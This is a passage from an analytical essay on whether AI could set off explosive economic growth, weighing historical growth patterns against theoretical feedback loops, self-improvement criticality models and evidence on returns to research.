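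Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might not amount to a transition in how people produce things. AI could become extremely good at problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and improve much more slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. A wider loop, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more computing, could help bring about a transition. This loop matters most for world product, but Cunningham and colleagues have only included it in their theory and have not yet estimated it.

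### The pattern alongside a known mechanism

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, bases his case for explosive growth mainly on theory. Most growth models imply explosive growth if machines take over both research and the production of goods, and he thinks automating research alone would be enough. This argument does not depend on the historical record, so evidence against the historical pattern would weaken his overall case only somewhat.

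Karnofsky also uses history to answer the objection that, because growth has been steady for so long, only very strong evidence could justify expecting a break this century. He replies that growth has not been steady over longer periods. Either a single accelerating curve or a series of growth modes is enough to support this reply, although he finds the curve more helpful.

The reply works even if the transitions do not form one kind, because it needs only one precedent, the acceleration of the past three centuries. That precedent removes a reason to dismiss forecasts of fast growth, but it does not establish a date, a rate or a probability.

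Using the pattern to support the theory risks counting the same evidence twice. A forecaster who trusts the long curve because of the feedback between ideas and output cannot then count the curve as separate evidence for that feedback. The pattern also becomes less useful once the mechanism is known, as Venn's patient shows. Once the doctor knows the state of John Smith's lungs and how the air in Madeira would affect them, Smith's nationality adds little. If researchers could measure every link from AI research to world product, they would learn almost nothing more from the jump in growth when farming began. They are far from being able to do this, so the pattern still has some value as a reminder that growth rates can change.

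The growth record also cannot show whether a new feedback loop has started. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development in which each generation of systems helps develop the next. Improvements amplify one another when a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number is above 1. In the model, this number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while it is still below 1.

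History is more useful for single links in the loop, because some of them have many past cases. Economists have measured the returns to research in industries from farming to semiconductors and found that steady progress requires ever more research effort. This is the kind of outside view that works for rail projects, and it suggests that better algorithms would not accelerate progress unless more capable machines added to the research effort. But the 15% threshold concerns how much research those machines add, and hardly any record of that exists from before 2025.
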